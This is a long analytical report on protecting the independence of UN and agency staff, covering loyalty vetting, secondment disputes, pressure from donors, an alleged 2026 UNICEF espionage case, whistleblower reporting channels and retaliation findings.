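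At UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency in Paris, the dispute was over contract renewals. Several American employees refused to cooperate with Washington's loyalty board, and the Director-General, Luther Evans, himself an American, declined to renew the fixed-term contracts of four of them. UNESCO staff disputes went to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which serves many organisations. In 1955 the tribunal ruled for the four. It reasoned that a head's discretion not to renew a contract must be used for the good of the organisation, not to carry out one member state's policy. UNESCO's board challenged the tribunal's jurisdiction, but the International Court upheld that jurisdiction in 1956.

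The UNESCO judgments protected staff better than the New York ones because they covered people whose contracts had expired. But Evans had stated that his reason was the employees' refusal to face the loyalty board, and later applicants would not have such clear evidence of motive.

The UN's legal adviser later recommended that Secretaries-General avoid relying on the 1952 jurists' report, partly because the tribunal had invalidated some of its conclusions. The executive order lasted much longer, though President Ford relaxed it in 1975, dropping the full field investigation in some cases. In 1984 an American appeals court held that the order's loyalty test violated the free-speech rights of a doctor who wanted to work for the World Health Organization.

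### Whether a government can veto a renewal

A seconded official who falls out with her government presents a harder problem than the Americans did, because she was expected to return. The Administrative Tribunal had held in an earlier case that secondment is an agreement among the releasing body, the receiving body and the employee. A government that is truly a party to it can reasonably expect a say in whether the secondment continues. But the UN sometimes treated people as seconded without checking. Meron thought that personnel officers might have assumed in good faith that a Czechoslovak employee named Levcik was on secondment because other East Europeans were. When the UN briefly extended his contract over Prague's objections, it assured the Czechoslovak mission that this was an exception and that close consultation was still the rule.

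Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official on secondment, applied for asylum in the United States in 1983 and resigned from his government post. The UN barred him from its headquarters, let his contract expire that December and refused him a career appointment. He relied on an Assembly resolution that entitled staff with five years' good service to "every reasonable consideration" for such an appointment. The Administrative Tribunal rejected his claim. It left the manner of giving that consideration to the Secretary-General, and saw no evidence that the Secretary-General had sought instructions from the Soviet government or let its wishes prevail.

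Yakimetz's lawyers could still turn to a committee of states that had the power to refer tribunal judgments to the International Court. In 1987 the Court let the judgment stand. It found unanimously that the tribunal had dealt with his case, and by a majority that it had not misread the Charter. The three dissenting judges believed that the Secretary-General had never really considered him, and that overlooking this threatened the independence of the whole service.

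He lost, but the opinions show that a government has no legal veto over the further employment of its nationals. The Court read the tribunal as having accepted that nothing in law prevented the UN from keeping him. The Secretary-General had said that a break with one's government is no ground for ending a contract, even for a seconded official. The tribunal had also mentioned a "widely held belief" that people who cut their ties with their country no longer qualify for UN employment, but the Court traced this to remarks by some delegates in 1953, which the Assembly never adopted.

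It is hard to prove that a home state interfered in an appointment. Yakimetz needed evidence of what the Secretary-General was thinking, and the Court added that the tribunal could not have ruled on the Soviet Union's conduct even if he had produced proof of pressure. An official in his position may have a valid right under Article 100 but no court in which to accuse the government that violated it.

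Three Chinese staff members, Qiu, Zhou and Yao, did better in 1990. The UN had declined to keep them on the grounds that China had seconded them and wanted them back. The Administrative Tribunal held that they were not on genuine secondment, so China's refusal to agree did not justify denying them consideration on their merits. Together with the earlier cases, the judgment means that a government has a say in whether staff stay on only if it genuinely seconded them.

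### Pressure from states other than one's own

A large donor may have as much influence over renewals as a home state does. JNS's *Senior staffer says UN didn't renew his contract* reports that Ben Davis, a director at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, told colleagues the agency had declined to extend his contract because of his part in moments of silence for Gaza and in technical work on famine there. The agency had reportedly told him that he had broken the rules on impartiality, and taking part in a public moment of silence could raise a real question about that. An Italian newspaper reported that the United States, the agency's largest donor, had pressed for his departure, but this claim is second-hand and unconfirmed. A tribunal would need to know whether the agency would have made the same decision without any donor pressure.

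José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. In 2000 its members reappointed him for a term running to 2005. In 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and openly called for his removal. Bustani maintained that it objected to his attempts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, because inspections there would have complicated the case for war. A special conference of member states dismissed him that April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

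Bustani took the organisation to the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which ruled for him in July 2003. It reasoned that a fixed term protects the independence of an executive head, and that this protection would be meaningless if the states that appointed him could end the term whenever they liked. It accepted that they might dismiss a head for grave misconduct, but only after a fair procedure in which he could defend himself before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had received no such hearing. The tribunal awarded him his lost pay for the rest of the term and 50,000 euros in moral damages. He did not get his post back, and by then an Argentine successor had held it for a year.

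The tribunal's judgment made it slower and more formal for the governing body, the obvious authority for the task, to remove a corrupt executive head. This drawback is not serious, because a hearing should still lead to a corrupt head's removal, and an honest head needs that hearing when a donor dislikes them.

### The allegation of August 2026

On 7 August 2026 a UN spokesman, Farhan Haq, confirmed that UNICEF was acting on "serious allegations" about an employee (Xinhua, *UNICEF taking action against staffer over alleged espionage for Israel*, 2026). Press reports named him as Yahav Lichner, the head of UNICEF's Washington office. He is accused of secretly giving confidential UN documents to Israeli diplomats in 2014 and 2015, while he was working for the UN Population Fund.

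The news outlet Drop Site based the allegation on emails from the hacked archive of Ron Prosor, Israel's ambassador to the UN at the time. Lichner had worked at Israel's UN mission until early 2014. According to the summary in N1's *Samo za vaše oči* ("For your eyes only"), the emails suggest that Prosor lobbied privately for the Population Fund to hire Lichner, with help from the American ambassador. In February 2015, while a UN commission was investigating Israel's conduct in the 2014 Gaza war, Lichner allegedly sent two Israeli diplomats a confidential account of meetings that the UN's human rights chief had held in Washington. One of the diplomats is said to have replied that he would have to approach members of Congress without mentioning the document.

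Haq said that such conduct, if it occurred, would be inconsistent with the Charter, the staff regulations and the standards of conduct. Güldoğan (2026) reported for the Anadolu news agency that Haq would not say whether the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), which audits the UN and investigates misconduct there, was looking into the matter. Lichner, Prosor and UNICEF did not reply to Drop Site's requests for comment. According to the latest reports, from 7 August, Lichner was on administrative leave and UNICEF had announced no finding.

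Handala, a hacking group thought to have links to Iranian intelligence, obtained the emails, and Iran has an obvious interest in embarrassing Israel. Investigators would have to establish that the emails are genuine and complete. The emails also date from his time at the Population Fund and do not show what he did at UNICEF.

If they are genuine, the arrangement went undetected for more than ten years and came to light through a theft rather than a UN check. The UN can dismiss people who leak, but it cannot prosecute them as a government can. Charles Petrie, a former UN assistant secretary-general, overstated this when he told Drop Site that the UN has no system for imposing consequences on them.

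### Permanent posts or loans

Permanent contracts offer the best protection against a home government, as the American staff discovered in 1953. They also cost more, and an organisation may have to spend decades employing people whose skills it no longer needs. In 1986 the Secretary-General argued that independence depended on staff being responsible to him alone and protected by the organisation, and not necessarily on permanent contracts.

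His argument works for pressure from governments but leaves out pressure from the Secretary-General, who decides whether to renew fixed-term contracts. Meron described that discretion as complete unless the employee had good reason to expect to stay. An official who has cut every tie to her government and whose contract is about to expire has little to fear from her ambassador but still depends on her boss. A seconded official depends more on her government and less on her boss. If the director-general refuses to renew her contract because she reported his brother's transport deal, she can return to a job and a pension at home.

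An organisation that replaces secondment with short contracts shifts control over its staff from governments to its own leader. Permanent posts weaken both kinds of control. Where limited money or changing needs rule out permanent posts, the next best arrangement would be long fixed terms, with someone other than the leader deciding on renewal. Secondment would suit specialists whose work does not involve their own government's interests. Between 1958 and 1975, only about one in five UN fixed-term appointments became a career appointment.

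### National quotas or open competition

The UN sets a target range of posts for each member state. In 1975, 138 states shared 2,400 of these posts. Budget contributions accounted for about 72 per cent of the calculation, membership for 20 per cent and population for 8 per cent. The American range was 358 to 523, and 485 Americans held posts. The system excluded clerical jobs, posts needing special language skills and some others.

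The case for quotas is that they stop any one country's nationals from taking over the staff, as Italians did at the agricultural institute. States with none of their own nationals in a secretariat may also doubt its impartiality, however fairly it recruits. Without quotas, open competition would favour countries with rich universities and fluent English speakers.

A quota need not give a government any say in who fills it. But if a ministry supplies the names, the organisation can choose only among people the government has already chosen. The organisation can avoid this by holding a competition within the quota, in which any qualified citizen may apply directly and examiners who do not answer to the government pick the winner. The UN already fills many junior posts through examinations open to nationals of under-represented countries. The practice is weakest for senior posts, where governments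 have the most to gain.

Tavadian recommends detailed hiring and promotion procedures, with transparent steps in a fixed order, so that a government has no chance to intervene. He also recommends a ban on dismissing anyone at a state's demand, and would mix nationalities within teams and move staff periodically between duty stations. Mixed teams seem especially useful, since an official who wants to favour her government must do so in front of colleagues from other countries.

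### Vetting by states or by the organisation

The best argument for letting states help vet staff is that governments have police records and intelligence files, which international organisations lack. A secretariat that vets its own staff can check degrees, references and business interests, but it will probably miss a trained spy.

But a state tests for loyalty to itself, which is nearly the opposite of what the organisation needs. Screening under Executive Order 10422 would have cleared an American who planned to report to Washington every week and flagged one who had attended politically suspect meetings in 1938. A state also has no reason to warn the organisation about its own agents. According to the allegation against Lichner, his former ambassador recommended him.

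The organisation should therefore vet candidates itself and treat what governments send only as evidence. It should ask governments for specific facts, show these to the candidate, and hear the reply before deciding by its own criteria. Since it already knows where recruits last worked, it can also, without an intelligence service or any accusation, keep those who come straight from a national mission away from files about their former government for the first few years.

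### What national ties are good for

Some founders of the international civil service wanted staff to keep their national identity. Harold Butler wrote in 1932, the year he became head of the ILO, that "a collection of colourless cosmopolitans" could never supply the range of experience an organisation needs, as the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation recalls. He thought people who had lived most of their lives abroad were of little use because they no longer represented the culture of their own country. An inspector who has worked in her country's chemical industry, for example, knows how factories there hide things. Secondment may be the only way to recruit her, since she will not give up a career at home for a three-year job.

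National ties also help an organisation get support. A former diplomat knows whom to call in her capital when a contribution is late, and can explain there why a programme matters. UNHCR's difficulty in September 2026 shows that these ties are useful, but also that a government can refuse to take the call.

Butler's argument supports hiring people with national experience, but not letting their governments pay them, recall them or decide whether to renew their contracts. In most jobs, an organisation can hire such people without giving their governments this control. Some dependence may be unavoidable when the organisation needs scarce experts whom only governments employ.

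The remaining benefit is information. Member states pay for the organisation and are supposed to supervise its head, but they see mostly what he shows them. The governing body may learn that the director-general is stealing only because a seconded official tells her ministry. But she can use the same private channel to pass a witness's name or an unpublished report to a government that wants to suppress it, and other members will not know that the channel exists. Hammarskjöld consulted governments through their missions, which let the organisation's head control the contact, but this does not help when the head is the one committing misconduct. Staff then need a way to reach the governing body that bypasses both their boss and their embassy.

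## Giving staff somewhere to report a superior

A bulletin that Secretary-General António Guterres issued in November 2017, ST/SGB/2017/2/Rev.1, determines where UN Secretariat staff may report evidence against a superior and whether the rules will protect them afterwards. The UN Ethics Office, which decides whether a staff member has suffered retaliation and recommends a remedy, applied the bulletin and helped to review it in 2025, according to the office's *Activities of the Ethics Office* (2026). In July 2026, *Documents and Resources*, the office's public list of the rules it works under, still gave the bulletin as current policy and listed no replacement.

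### Who may report what, and to whom

The French text of the bulletin, the United Nations' *Protection contre les représailles des personnes qui signalent des manquements* (2017), contains the same duty to report and the same right to protection against retaliation as the standards of conduct. Retaliation means harming someone, or threatening to, in response to a protected activity. The protection also covers interns, UN Volunteers, individual contractors and consultants. A January 2017 version, the United Nations' *Protection against retaliation for reporting misconduct* (2017), left out contractors and consultants, although they may well handle the same invoices as staff.

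The rules forbid punishment for a protected activity, which means reporting misconduct or cooperating with an audit or investigation. Misconduct can be a breach of the Charter, the staff or financial rules, or the standards of conduct, or an order to commit such a breach. The official whose chief told her to cut a paragraph about arms shipments could therefore report the order itself. The bulletin also protects reports of any wrongdoing that would manifestly harm the organisation's interests, operations or governance, whoever is responsible, so a complaint about a Secretary-General can qualify even if a lawyer argues that the Secretary-General is not a "staff member".

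The person reporting has to act in good faith, supply information or evidence that supports a reasonable belief that misconduct occurred, and report within six years of learning of it. She does not have to prove her case. Spreading rumours is not protected, and a deliberately false report is itself misconduct.

The bulletin names four recipients for reports: OIOS, the Assistant Secretary-General for human resources, the head of the department concerned and, for sexual exploitation and abuse, a special focal point. The Ethics Office is not one of them. The UN Ethics Office's *Protection Against Retaliation* directs staff to OIOS or to the "responsible official" in their own part of the organisation. According to the United Nations' *Compendium of Disciplinary Measures*, every report must be brought to OIOS's attention, and OIOS then either keeps it or refers it to a responsible official.

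A referral gives that official a great deal of power. The official assesses the complaint and may appoint the panel that investigates it, as the United Nations' *Visualization of the investigative and disciplinary process* (2025) sets out. After the panel reports, the official can close the case, send it to human resources for possible discipline or treat it as a management matter, according to the United Nations' *How prohibited conduct and formal complaints come about*. This is a reasonable way to handle a clerk accused of padding expenses, but it works less well as the accused becomes more senior, because fewer managers are free to judge the case.

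The same is true of preventive protection. If OIOS thinks a report puts someone at risk, it can tell the Ethics Office, with that person's consent, and the Ethics Office can ask senior managers to watch over them. OIOS made ten such referrals in 2025. An article by the Ethics Office in UN Today gives the example of a man who reports his section chief three months before his contract is up for renewal. The office would recommend that the renewal process be fair. That may help him if the managers above the section chief are honest, but when someone reports a Secretary-General, there is no higher manager for the office to ask.

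### Taking a report outside

The four recipients do not include the General Assembly or the Security Council. Section 4 of the bulletin treats any person or body beyond the established internal mechanisms as external. On a literal reading, an official who gives the President of the General Assembly evidence against the Secretary-General makes an external disclosure, just as she would by going to a newspaper.

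Section 4 protects external disclosure only if it is necessary to avoid serious harm, the internal channels are unusable, and the person accepts no payment or other benefit for it.

Three kinds of harm count: a significant threat to public health and safety, "substantive damage" to the organisation's operations, and violations of national or international law. Most thefts break some national law, so an official with evidence of stolen funds should be able to cite the third. But the disclosure must "avoid" the harm, and it cannot avoid a theft that happened last year. She therefore needs evidence that something will go wrong, or keep going wrong, if she stays silent, such as a payment order dated next month. She also has to show that a less drastic step would not have prevented the harm.

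She can show that the internal channels were unusable in any of three ways. The first two concern the people who would receive her report. She may have had grounds to believe that they would retaliate against her, or they may have been likely to hide or destroy the evidence. Fear of the accused is therefore not enough unless he controls the recipient. Section 4 does not make clear whether an official who distrusts her head of department must still try OIOS, so it is safest to assume that she must.

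The last way to qualify is to have reported the same information internally and heard nothing in writing about its status for six months. She needs a dated copy of her report. This test is the easiest to prove, but it is also the easiest for the organisation to defeat, because a short letter saying the matter is under assessment would arguably be enough.

The ban on benefits plainly rules out selling the story. It might also cover a newspaper's offer to pay her legal fees, since the text refers to any benefit from any party.

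Nobody has to rule on these conditions in advance. The Ethics Office gives confidential advice, but nothing in the bulletin makes that advice binding. The office decides whether a staff member engaged in a protected activity only after she has suffered or been threatened with retaliation and has asked for protection. If it finds that she misjudged one condition, she loses the protection and may face discipline for breaching confidentiality. The Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers, welcomed the January 2017 version as an improvement but judged it too weak to satisfy American funding law in *New Policy Fails to Meet Standards Required for Full US Contribution* (2017).

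The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, sets a stricter test for reporting externally in its *Policy for Reporting Misconduct and Protection Against Retaliation* (2025). Violations of law are not among the harms that justify an external report, although staff need only a reasonable basis for believing that disclosure was necessary. An earlier anonymous report does not count towards the six-month rule. Taken literally, the clause requires even someone who fears that every internal channel will lead to retaliation to have already reported under their own name.

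The ITU also requires that the external report "does not damage ITU's reputation". An accurate report that the head of the ITU had committed theft would almost certainly damage it. If the ITU applied this condition as written, it would mainly protect external disclosures too trivial to harm its reputation.

### Who investigates the person at the top

In 2020 the Joint Inspection Unit, the UN system's external oversight body, reviewed how organisations handle allegations against their executive heads. *Review of the State of the Investigation Function* (Roscher, 2020) found the position "quite clear" in the UN Secretariat and in funds and programmes such as UNICEF. The Secretary-General appoints the heads of the funds and programmes, who are subject to the Secretariat's rules on investigation and discipline. This settles how an allegation against the head of UNICEF is handled, but not one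 against the Secretary-General, whom no one in the Secretariat appoints. The 2017 bulletin has no separate procedure for a complaint against the Secretary-General, so OIOS is the obvious place to take one.

OIOS (2026) describes itself as operationally independent, but also says it helps the Secretary-General carry out his oversight responsibilities. Under the General Assembly resolution that created it, the Secretary-General needs the Assembly's approval to appoint its head, who serves a single five-year term, and to dismiss them, which he can do only for cause. These rules make it harder for a Secretary-General to get rid of an investigator, but they include no procedure for handling findings against him.

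OIOS is better placed to investigate the heads of other agencies, because it does not work for them. Two of the specialised agencies use it this way, according to a comparison in the *Information Note* (2025) that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) prepared while drafting its own procedure. At the International Civil Aviation Organization, OIOS receives the complaint, decides whether to investigate and carries out any investigation. It then closes the case or refers it to the president of the agency's Council. The World Meteorological Organization has a similar arrangement.

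Other agencies rely on their own oversight directors, who report to the person under suspicion. At UNESCO and the UN Industrial Development Organization, the oversight director receives a complaint against the Director-General and can close it after an initial review. The World Health Organization also lets its oversight director make the first assessment, but the director must immediately pass the allegation to a committee of independent experts. This safeguard requires little extra work, and it discourages the director from burying a complaint because the committee has also seen it.

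Roscher recommended that every organisation adopt a formal procedure by the end of 2021. By September 2025 the Food and Agriculture Organization still had only a draft, the International Labour Organization was developing one, and the International Maritime Organization had a rule on who investigates but no specific procedures.

The ITU's procedure covers its elected officials, including its Secretary-General. Allegations go to the chair of the ITU Council, a body of 48 member states that governs the organisation between its main conferences, and to the chair of a committee of six independent experts. The committee advises whether the allegation is serious and credible. The Council chair may then order a preliminary review by OIOS or, if OIOS is unavailable, by another outside investigator. After further advice from the committee, the Council chair either closes the case or orders a full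 investigation. After that investigation, the Council chair either closes the case or sends it to the Council for disciplinary proceedings.

The accused makes none of these decisions. The weak point is that the Council chair, who represents one government, can end the case at several stages. But the expert committee will know if the chair ignores its advice, and the chair must report to the Council every year on how such allegations were handled.

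The European Union gives staff more choice about whom to tell. Article 22a of its Staff Regulations requires officials to report suspected fraud or serious breaches of duty in writing. They can report to their superior, to the top officials of their institution or directly to the European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF). The duty also covers wrongdoing by members of an institution, such as European Commissioners. Under Article 22b, officials may then take the same information to the president of the Commission, the Council, the Parliament or the Court of Auditors, or to the European Ombudsman. They must honestly and reasonably believe it to be substantially true. They must also have given OLAF or their institution the time it set for acting on the first report, unless they can show that this period was unreasonable. Article 22c requires each institution to have a procedure for complaints from officials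 about their treatment after reporting.

An EU official who suspects the president of the Commission of wrongdoing can thus take her evidence to the president of the Parliament, who does not depend on the suspect. She does not have to prove that her own institution would have punished her or destroyed the evidence. Article 22b does not protect disclosures to journalists, while section 4 of the UN bulletin allows disclosure to any outside recipient. Even so, the EU's exception will be much easier to use in practice.

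### Whether staff should have to report internally first

The main argument for internal reporting is fairness to the accused. Under Staff Rule 10.3, quoted in UN Today's *Is our investigations process fit for purpose*, the UN cannot discipline staff until it has notified them in writing of the formal allegations and let them respond. A newspaper, by contrast, may ask for comment the afternoon before it publishes. This protection matters for executive heads too, since they have political enemies. An FAO committee discussing complaints against the agency's Director-General noted that some might be politically motivated. José Bustani's removal from the chemical weapons agency suggests the worry is reasonable.

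Internal reporting also protects other people. A file on sexual abuse may contain the victims' names, and a file on a massacre may identify witnesses who live near the killers. Once a copy has left the organisation, no one can recall it. Publicity can also give a suspect time to destroy evidence before investigators arrive. These risks vary widely, however, and leaking inflated invoices would endanger few bystanders.

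*Whistleblowing* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, makes the employer's case for internal reporting, arguing that it lets a company find problems early and resolve them "while maintaining control". That is sensible advice when the suspect is a regional manager, but if the suspect runs the organisation, an internal report may leave the suspect in control of how it is handled.

Internal channels can also be slow. Roscher found that complaints had risen faster than investigators' resources in most organisations, causing backlogs and longer investigations. Many investigation offices also lacked adequate safeguards against management interference. An earlier review by the same inspection body covered 23 retaliation policies across 28 organisations. Third World Network quotes its finding that these policies were inconsistent, including in their reporting channels. Lieberman (2018), in *UN report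 finds gaps, lack of protection for whistleblowers*, reported its conclusion that staff who witness misconduct are unlikely to report it. If staff distrust the internal channels, requiring them to go there first may stop them from reporting at all.

Requiring staff to report internally first is still the better rule for complaints about most superiors, because OIOS or a more senior manager can act against them. When the complaint is about an executive head, the rules should count the chair of the governing body and an independent expert committee as internal recipients. Both can keep names confidential and give the accused a hearing, and neither needs the head's permission to act. Diplomats on the governing body may leak or trade favours, which is a good reason to involve the experts as well.

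Staff should be protected if they take a report elsewhere because those recipients missed a fixed deadline or because waiting would endanger someone. A six-month wait may be bearable when the harm is financial and the records are safe, but it is far too long when soldiers are abusing children, the subject of the report that Anders Kompass gave to France.

### One official's documents

Suppose a finance officer in the UN Secretariat has invoices showing that a hypothetical Secretary-General pays his brother's rent from a fund for refugees. The next payment is due in a month.

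| Where she can go | What can happen next | Who controls the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the department concerned | The report goes to OIOS | A subordinate of the accused |
| Assistant Secretary-General for human resources | The report goes to OIOS | A subordinate of the accused |
| Focal point for sexual exploitation and abuse | Nothing useful, since the complaint is about money | A subordinate of the accused |
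| OIOS | It investigates or refers the report | The head of OIOS, whom the accused cannot dismiss alone; after a referral, a subordinate |
| Ethics Office | It gives advice but does not take the report | An official who answers to the accused |
| Someone outside | The recipient investigates, publishes or does nothing | The recipient, though the Ethics Office judges whether she has protection |

OIOS is clearly her best choice. She should keep copies of the invoices and a dated record of what she sent. If OIOS refers the complaint to a responsible official, the decision passes to someone whose boss is the accused. If it investigates and confirms the payments, the findings ordinarily go to human resources for possible discipline. According to a United Nations guide to disciplinary cases, the Secretary-General has broad discretion over what counts as misconduct and what penalty to impose, so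 the accused would be deciding his own case. OIOS could take its findings to the General Assembly, which receives its annual reports, but the Charter contains no procedure for the Assembly to remove a Secretary-General.

The Ethics Office can tell a staff member how to report and may try to arrange preventive measures. But its head is appointed by and accountable to the Secretary-General under the bulletin that set up the office (United Nations, 2005). The office now presents its annual report directly to the General Assembly, so it can at least reach member states.

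She might prefer to send the invoices to an ambassador or the Joint Inspection Unit. The coming payment helps her show that disclosure is necessary, and she has not asked for money. But unless she has evidence that OIOS itself would retaliate or destroy the invoices, she probably has to report there first and wait six months. The brother's rent would continue in the meantime, and if OIOS wrote to her about the status of her report, she could lose the option of going to the ambassador or the Unit.

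At the ITU, she would have a better chance of an independent decision, because her allegation would go to the Council chair and the chair of the expert committee. But the ITU's internal oversight unit would still receive her complaint, keep the investigation file and act as her contact point. The unit's chief would therefore know who she was and what she had sent, and the Secretary-General, whom she is accusing, decides whether to discipline that chief. She would be wise to give both chairs their own copies of what she sends.

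From then on, the Council chair controls whether the case proceeds, outside investigators gather the facts, and the Council decides on discipline. Her own position is less secure. During the investigation, she may need a transfer away from the Secretary-General's allies, paid leave, or a halt to a decision to end her contract. Under the ITU's policy, the Secretary-General decides whether to grant any of these, with no exception for cases in which the Secretary-General is the accused.

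## Deciding whether a whistleblower has been punished

An official who reports a superior may find a few months later that her contract is ending or that her work has gone to a colleague. The superior will usually give an ordinary reason, such as a budget cut or a poor appraisal, and sometimes it will be true. At the UN, the Ethics Office has to tell retaliation from normal management, but only the Administration (the UN as an employer, headed by the Secretary-General) can reverse a dismissal or discipline anyone.

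### How a claim moves through the UN

UN Today gives the example of a staff member who reports procurement fraud to OIOS and, once the interviews begin, loses her duties and the people she supervises. Under the United Nations bulletin of November 2017, she has six months from learning of these changes to ask the Ethics Office for protection.

The office begins with a preliminary review. It checks whether she took part in a protected activity, and reporting fraud to OIOS clearly counts as one. It also checks whether there is a prima facie case that this activity contributed to what happened to her, meaning that the claim has enough initial support to justify an investigation. Departments must hand over the records the office asks for, except medical files and confidential OIOS files. The office aims to finish within 30 days of receiving all the information it requested. According to the UN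 Ethics Office, it met that target in every case in 2025, but a claimant may wait much longer if a department is slow to send its files.

If the office finds no prima facie case, it tells her so in writing. It may point her towards mediation, or warn the head of her department about a management problem. She then has 30 days to ask for a review by the alternate chair of the Ethics Panel, a group of ethics officials from different parts of the UN. The alternate chair asks her and the Administration for comments, and can still recommend an investigation.

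If the office finds a prima facie case, it passes the claim to OIOS, which aims to report within 120 days. Where OIOS may have a conflict of interest, the office can ask the Secretary-General to choose another investigator. It can also ask him to protect the whistleblower in the meantime by suspending the decision she complained about, moving her temporarily or putting her on special leave with full pay.

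The Ethics Office then examines the investigators' report and evidence for itself and decides whether retaliation occurred. If it did, the office recommends a remedy to the head of the whistleblower's department, such as restoring her duties or transferring either her or the person who retaliated. The head has 30 days to respond. If the response is unsatisfactory, the office can take the matter to the Secretary-General, who has another 30 days to respond. The office may also recommend that human resources consider disciplining the retaliator.

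This works best when the retaliator is a middle manager whose superiors have no reason to protect him. The bulletin makes no exception for accusations against the Secretary-General. If the finance officer with the rent invoices had accused him, he would still decide whether she got paid leave, whether anyone other than OIOS investigated her treatment and, in the end, whether she got her job back.

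### What each side has to prove

A whistleblower needs fairly little proof at the start. An ethics office typically asks whether the information it has received supports a reasonable belief that retaliation occurred, according to Cronin and Afifi's *Review of whistle-blower policies and practices in United Nations system organizations* (2018), a study for the Joint Inspection Unit. Her report need only have contributed to the harm and need not have been the main reason for it. It would help her to show that her manager knew about the report, acted against her soon afterwards and had praised her work until then.

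After the office refers the case to OIOS, the burden of proof moves to the Administration, which must meet it with "clear and convincing" evidence. The bulletin does not define the phrase, but lawyers generally take it to mean "highly probable", a standard between the "more likely than not" of most civil cases and the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal trials. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the claimant wins. This is fair because the Administration holds the files and knows why it acted.

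The Administration's burden of proof has become easier to meet. The UN's first policy, from 2005, required it to show that it would have taken the same action if the whistleblower had reported nothing (the policy appears in the UN Appeals Tribunal's *Wasserstrom v. Secretary-General of the United Nations*, 2014). A restructuring plan dated before her report would be good evidence of this. Since January 2017, the Administration can also win by proving that its purpose was not to punish, intimidate or injure her. The present bulletin keeps this alternative.

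Suppose a manager moves a whistleblower to another team because her colleagues, angry that she reported one of them, refuse to work with her. Under the 2005 test, the move would be retaliation, because he would not have moved her if she had kept quiet. Under the present test, he can reply that he only wanted peace in the office. Even if he is sincere, she has still lost her post because she reported a colleague.

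In its report for 2025, the UN Ethics Office says the administration must prove *both* points, which would be much better for claimants. But the bulletin joins them with "or", and a tribunal would presumably follow the bulletin.

### The figures for 2021 to 2025

The Ethics Office received 284 enquiries about retaliation in 2025. Of these, 182 were requests for advice, 20 were requests for the office's director to review decisions by other UN ethics offices, and 10 were preventive referrals from OIOS. The other 72 were new claims, up from 56 the year before. Because most enquiries were not claims, dividing the year's five findings of retaliation by 284 would be misleading, and the number of completed preliminary reviews is a better denominator.

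| Year | Completed preliminary reviews | Prima facie findings | Share of reviews | Determinations of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 34 | 3 | 8.8% | 0 |
| 2022 | 45 | 11 | 24.4% | 1 |
| 2023 | 40 | 3 | 7.5% | 4 |
| 2024 | 55 | 12 | 21.8% | 4 |
| 2025 | 49 | 10 | 20.4% | 5 |
| Total | 223 | 39 | 17.5% | 14 |

Over the five years, about one review in six led to an investigation. The number of retaliation determinations was equal to 36 per cent of prima facie findings and 6.3 per cent of reviews. In 2025 alone, these figures were 50 per cent and 10.2 per cent.

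These last rates are only rough, because the columns do not follow the same cases. Of the five determinations in 2025, three concerned claims from 2023 and one a claim from 2024. Some of the 39 prima facie cases may still end in a finding of retaliation. Completed investigations give a cleaner measure. The office received ten investigation reports in 2025 and found retaliation in five of those cases. A claimant whose case is fully investigated therefore has a reasonable chance of success, but she may have to wait. The claims from 2023 took at least a year to decide, and OIOS aims to complete an investigation within 120 days.

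### Reviews by the Ethics Panel

The Ethics Panel consists of the heads of the ethics offices in the Secretariat and in separately run bodies such as UNICEF. The director of the Secretariat's Ethics Office chairs it and reviews decisions by the other offices. An alternate chair from another body reviews decisions by the director's own office. In 2025 the alternate came first from UN-Women and then from the UN Development Programme.

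The chair completed ten reviews in 2025 and reversed four of the decisions. In the previous four years, reviews by the chair had reversed only three of 30. The alternate chair upheld 17 of the Secretariat's decisions in 2025 and overturned two, including cases left over from earlier years.

Four reversals are too few to establish a trend, and the error rate across all decisions is probably lower than 40 per cent because only disappointed claimants ask for a review. Even so, in four cases the claimant would have been left with the wrong decision if she had not asked for one. The Panel's members are also colleagues who review one another's work, which may make them reluctant to overturn it. And under the Secretariat's bulletin, a claimant can go to the alternate chair only if she fails at the preliminary stage, not if she loses after an OIOS investigation.

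Many other organisations had no outside review when Cronin and Afifi examined them. The ILO Administrative Tribunal had ruled for the complainant in 66 per cent of its retaliation-related cases, all from organisations without an independent appeal. People with weak cases may give up before they reach a tribunal, which would raise that figure, but it is still much higher than one would expect if the ethics offices had usually been right.

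### Why so few claims succeed

Critics think the procedure filters out real whistleblowers. The Government Accountability Project's *UN Issues Strengthened but Insufficient Whistleblower Protection Policy* (2017) accuses OIOS of helping to retaliate against whistleblowers while remaining responsible for investigating their claims. It calls for an outside inquiry into how the UN applied its earlier policy. Maslen also calls the number of approved cases "notably low", but two of her paper's reviewers came from the Government Accountability Project, so her opinion is not fully independent.

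The Ethics Office says that some of the concerns it receives fall outside the policy, and it sends these to mediators, staff lawyers or human resources. Someone with a genuine grievance about a promotion may call it retaliation without having reported any misconduct. In one case summarised by the United Nations, the Appeals Tribunal found no evidence that the employee was a whistleblower except his own assertion. He had disagreed with his managers about work, and they had declined to renew his contract because of a performance rating he had already had a chance to contest.

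The published totals fit both explanations. To show which is right, the office would have to publish why each claim failed. If most claimants had reported no misconduct, the low rate would be largely harmless. If most had reported misconduct but could not show that their later treatment was linked to the report, the critics would have a stronger case, because managers usually hold the evidence of such a link. Outsiders could also re-examine a random sample of rejected files without knowing the original decisions. And the UN could check how many rejected claimants still worked there two years later, compared with similar colleagues who had reported nothing.

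The best wider evidence comes from the Joint Inspection Unit's review. Between 2012 and 2016, staff in 18 organisations formally reported 278 cases of retaliation. Ethics offices and their equivalents found a prima facie case in 62 (22 per cent), and investigations confirmed 20 (7 per cent). The Secretariat's rates since 2021 are close to these, although the UN rewrote its policy in between. The two sets of figures cover different organisations and count cases differently, so their similarity is only weak evidence that the new rules did not make claims much more likely to succeed.

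The review also surveyed staff across the UN system. Forty-five per cent of respondents said they had witnessed misconduct in the previous five years, but fewer than half had reported it. Staff with permanent contracts reported it more often (51.3 per cent) than those on fixed terms (47.4 per cent) or temporary appointments (39.3 per cent), as one would expect if staff feared their contracts would not be renewed. Among those who had reported misconduct or taken part in an audit or investigation, 12.8 per cent said they had suffered retaliation.

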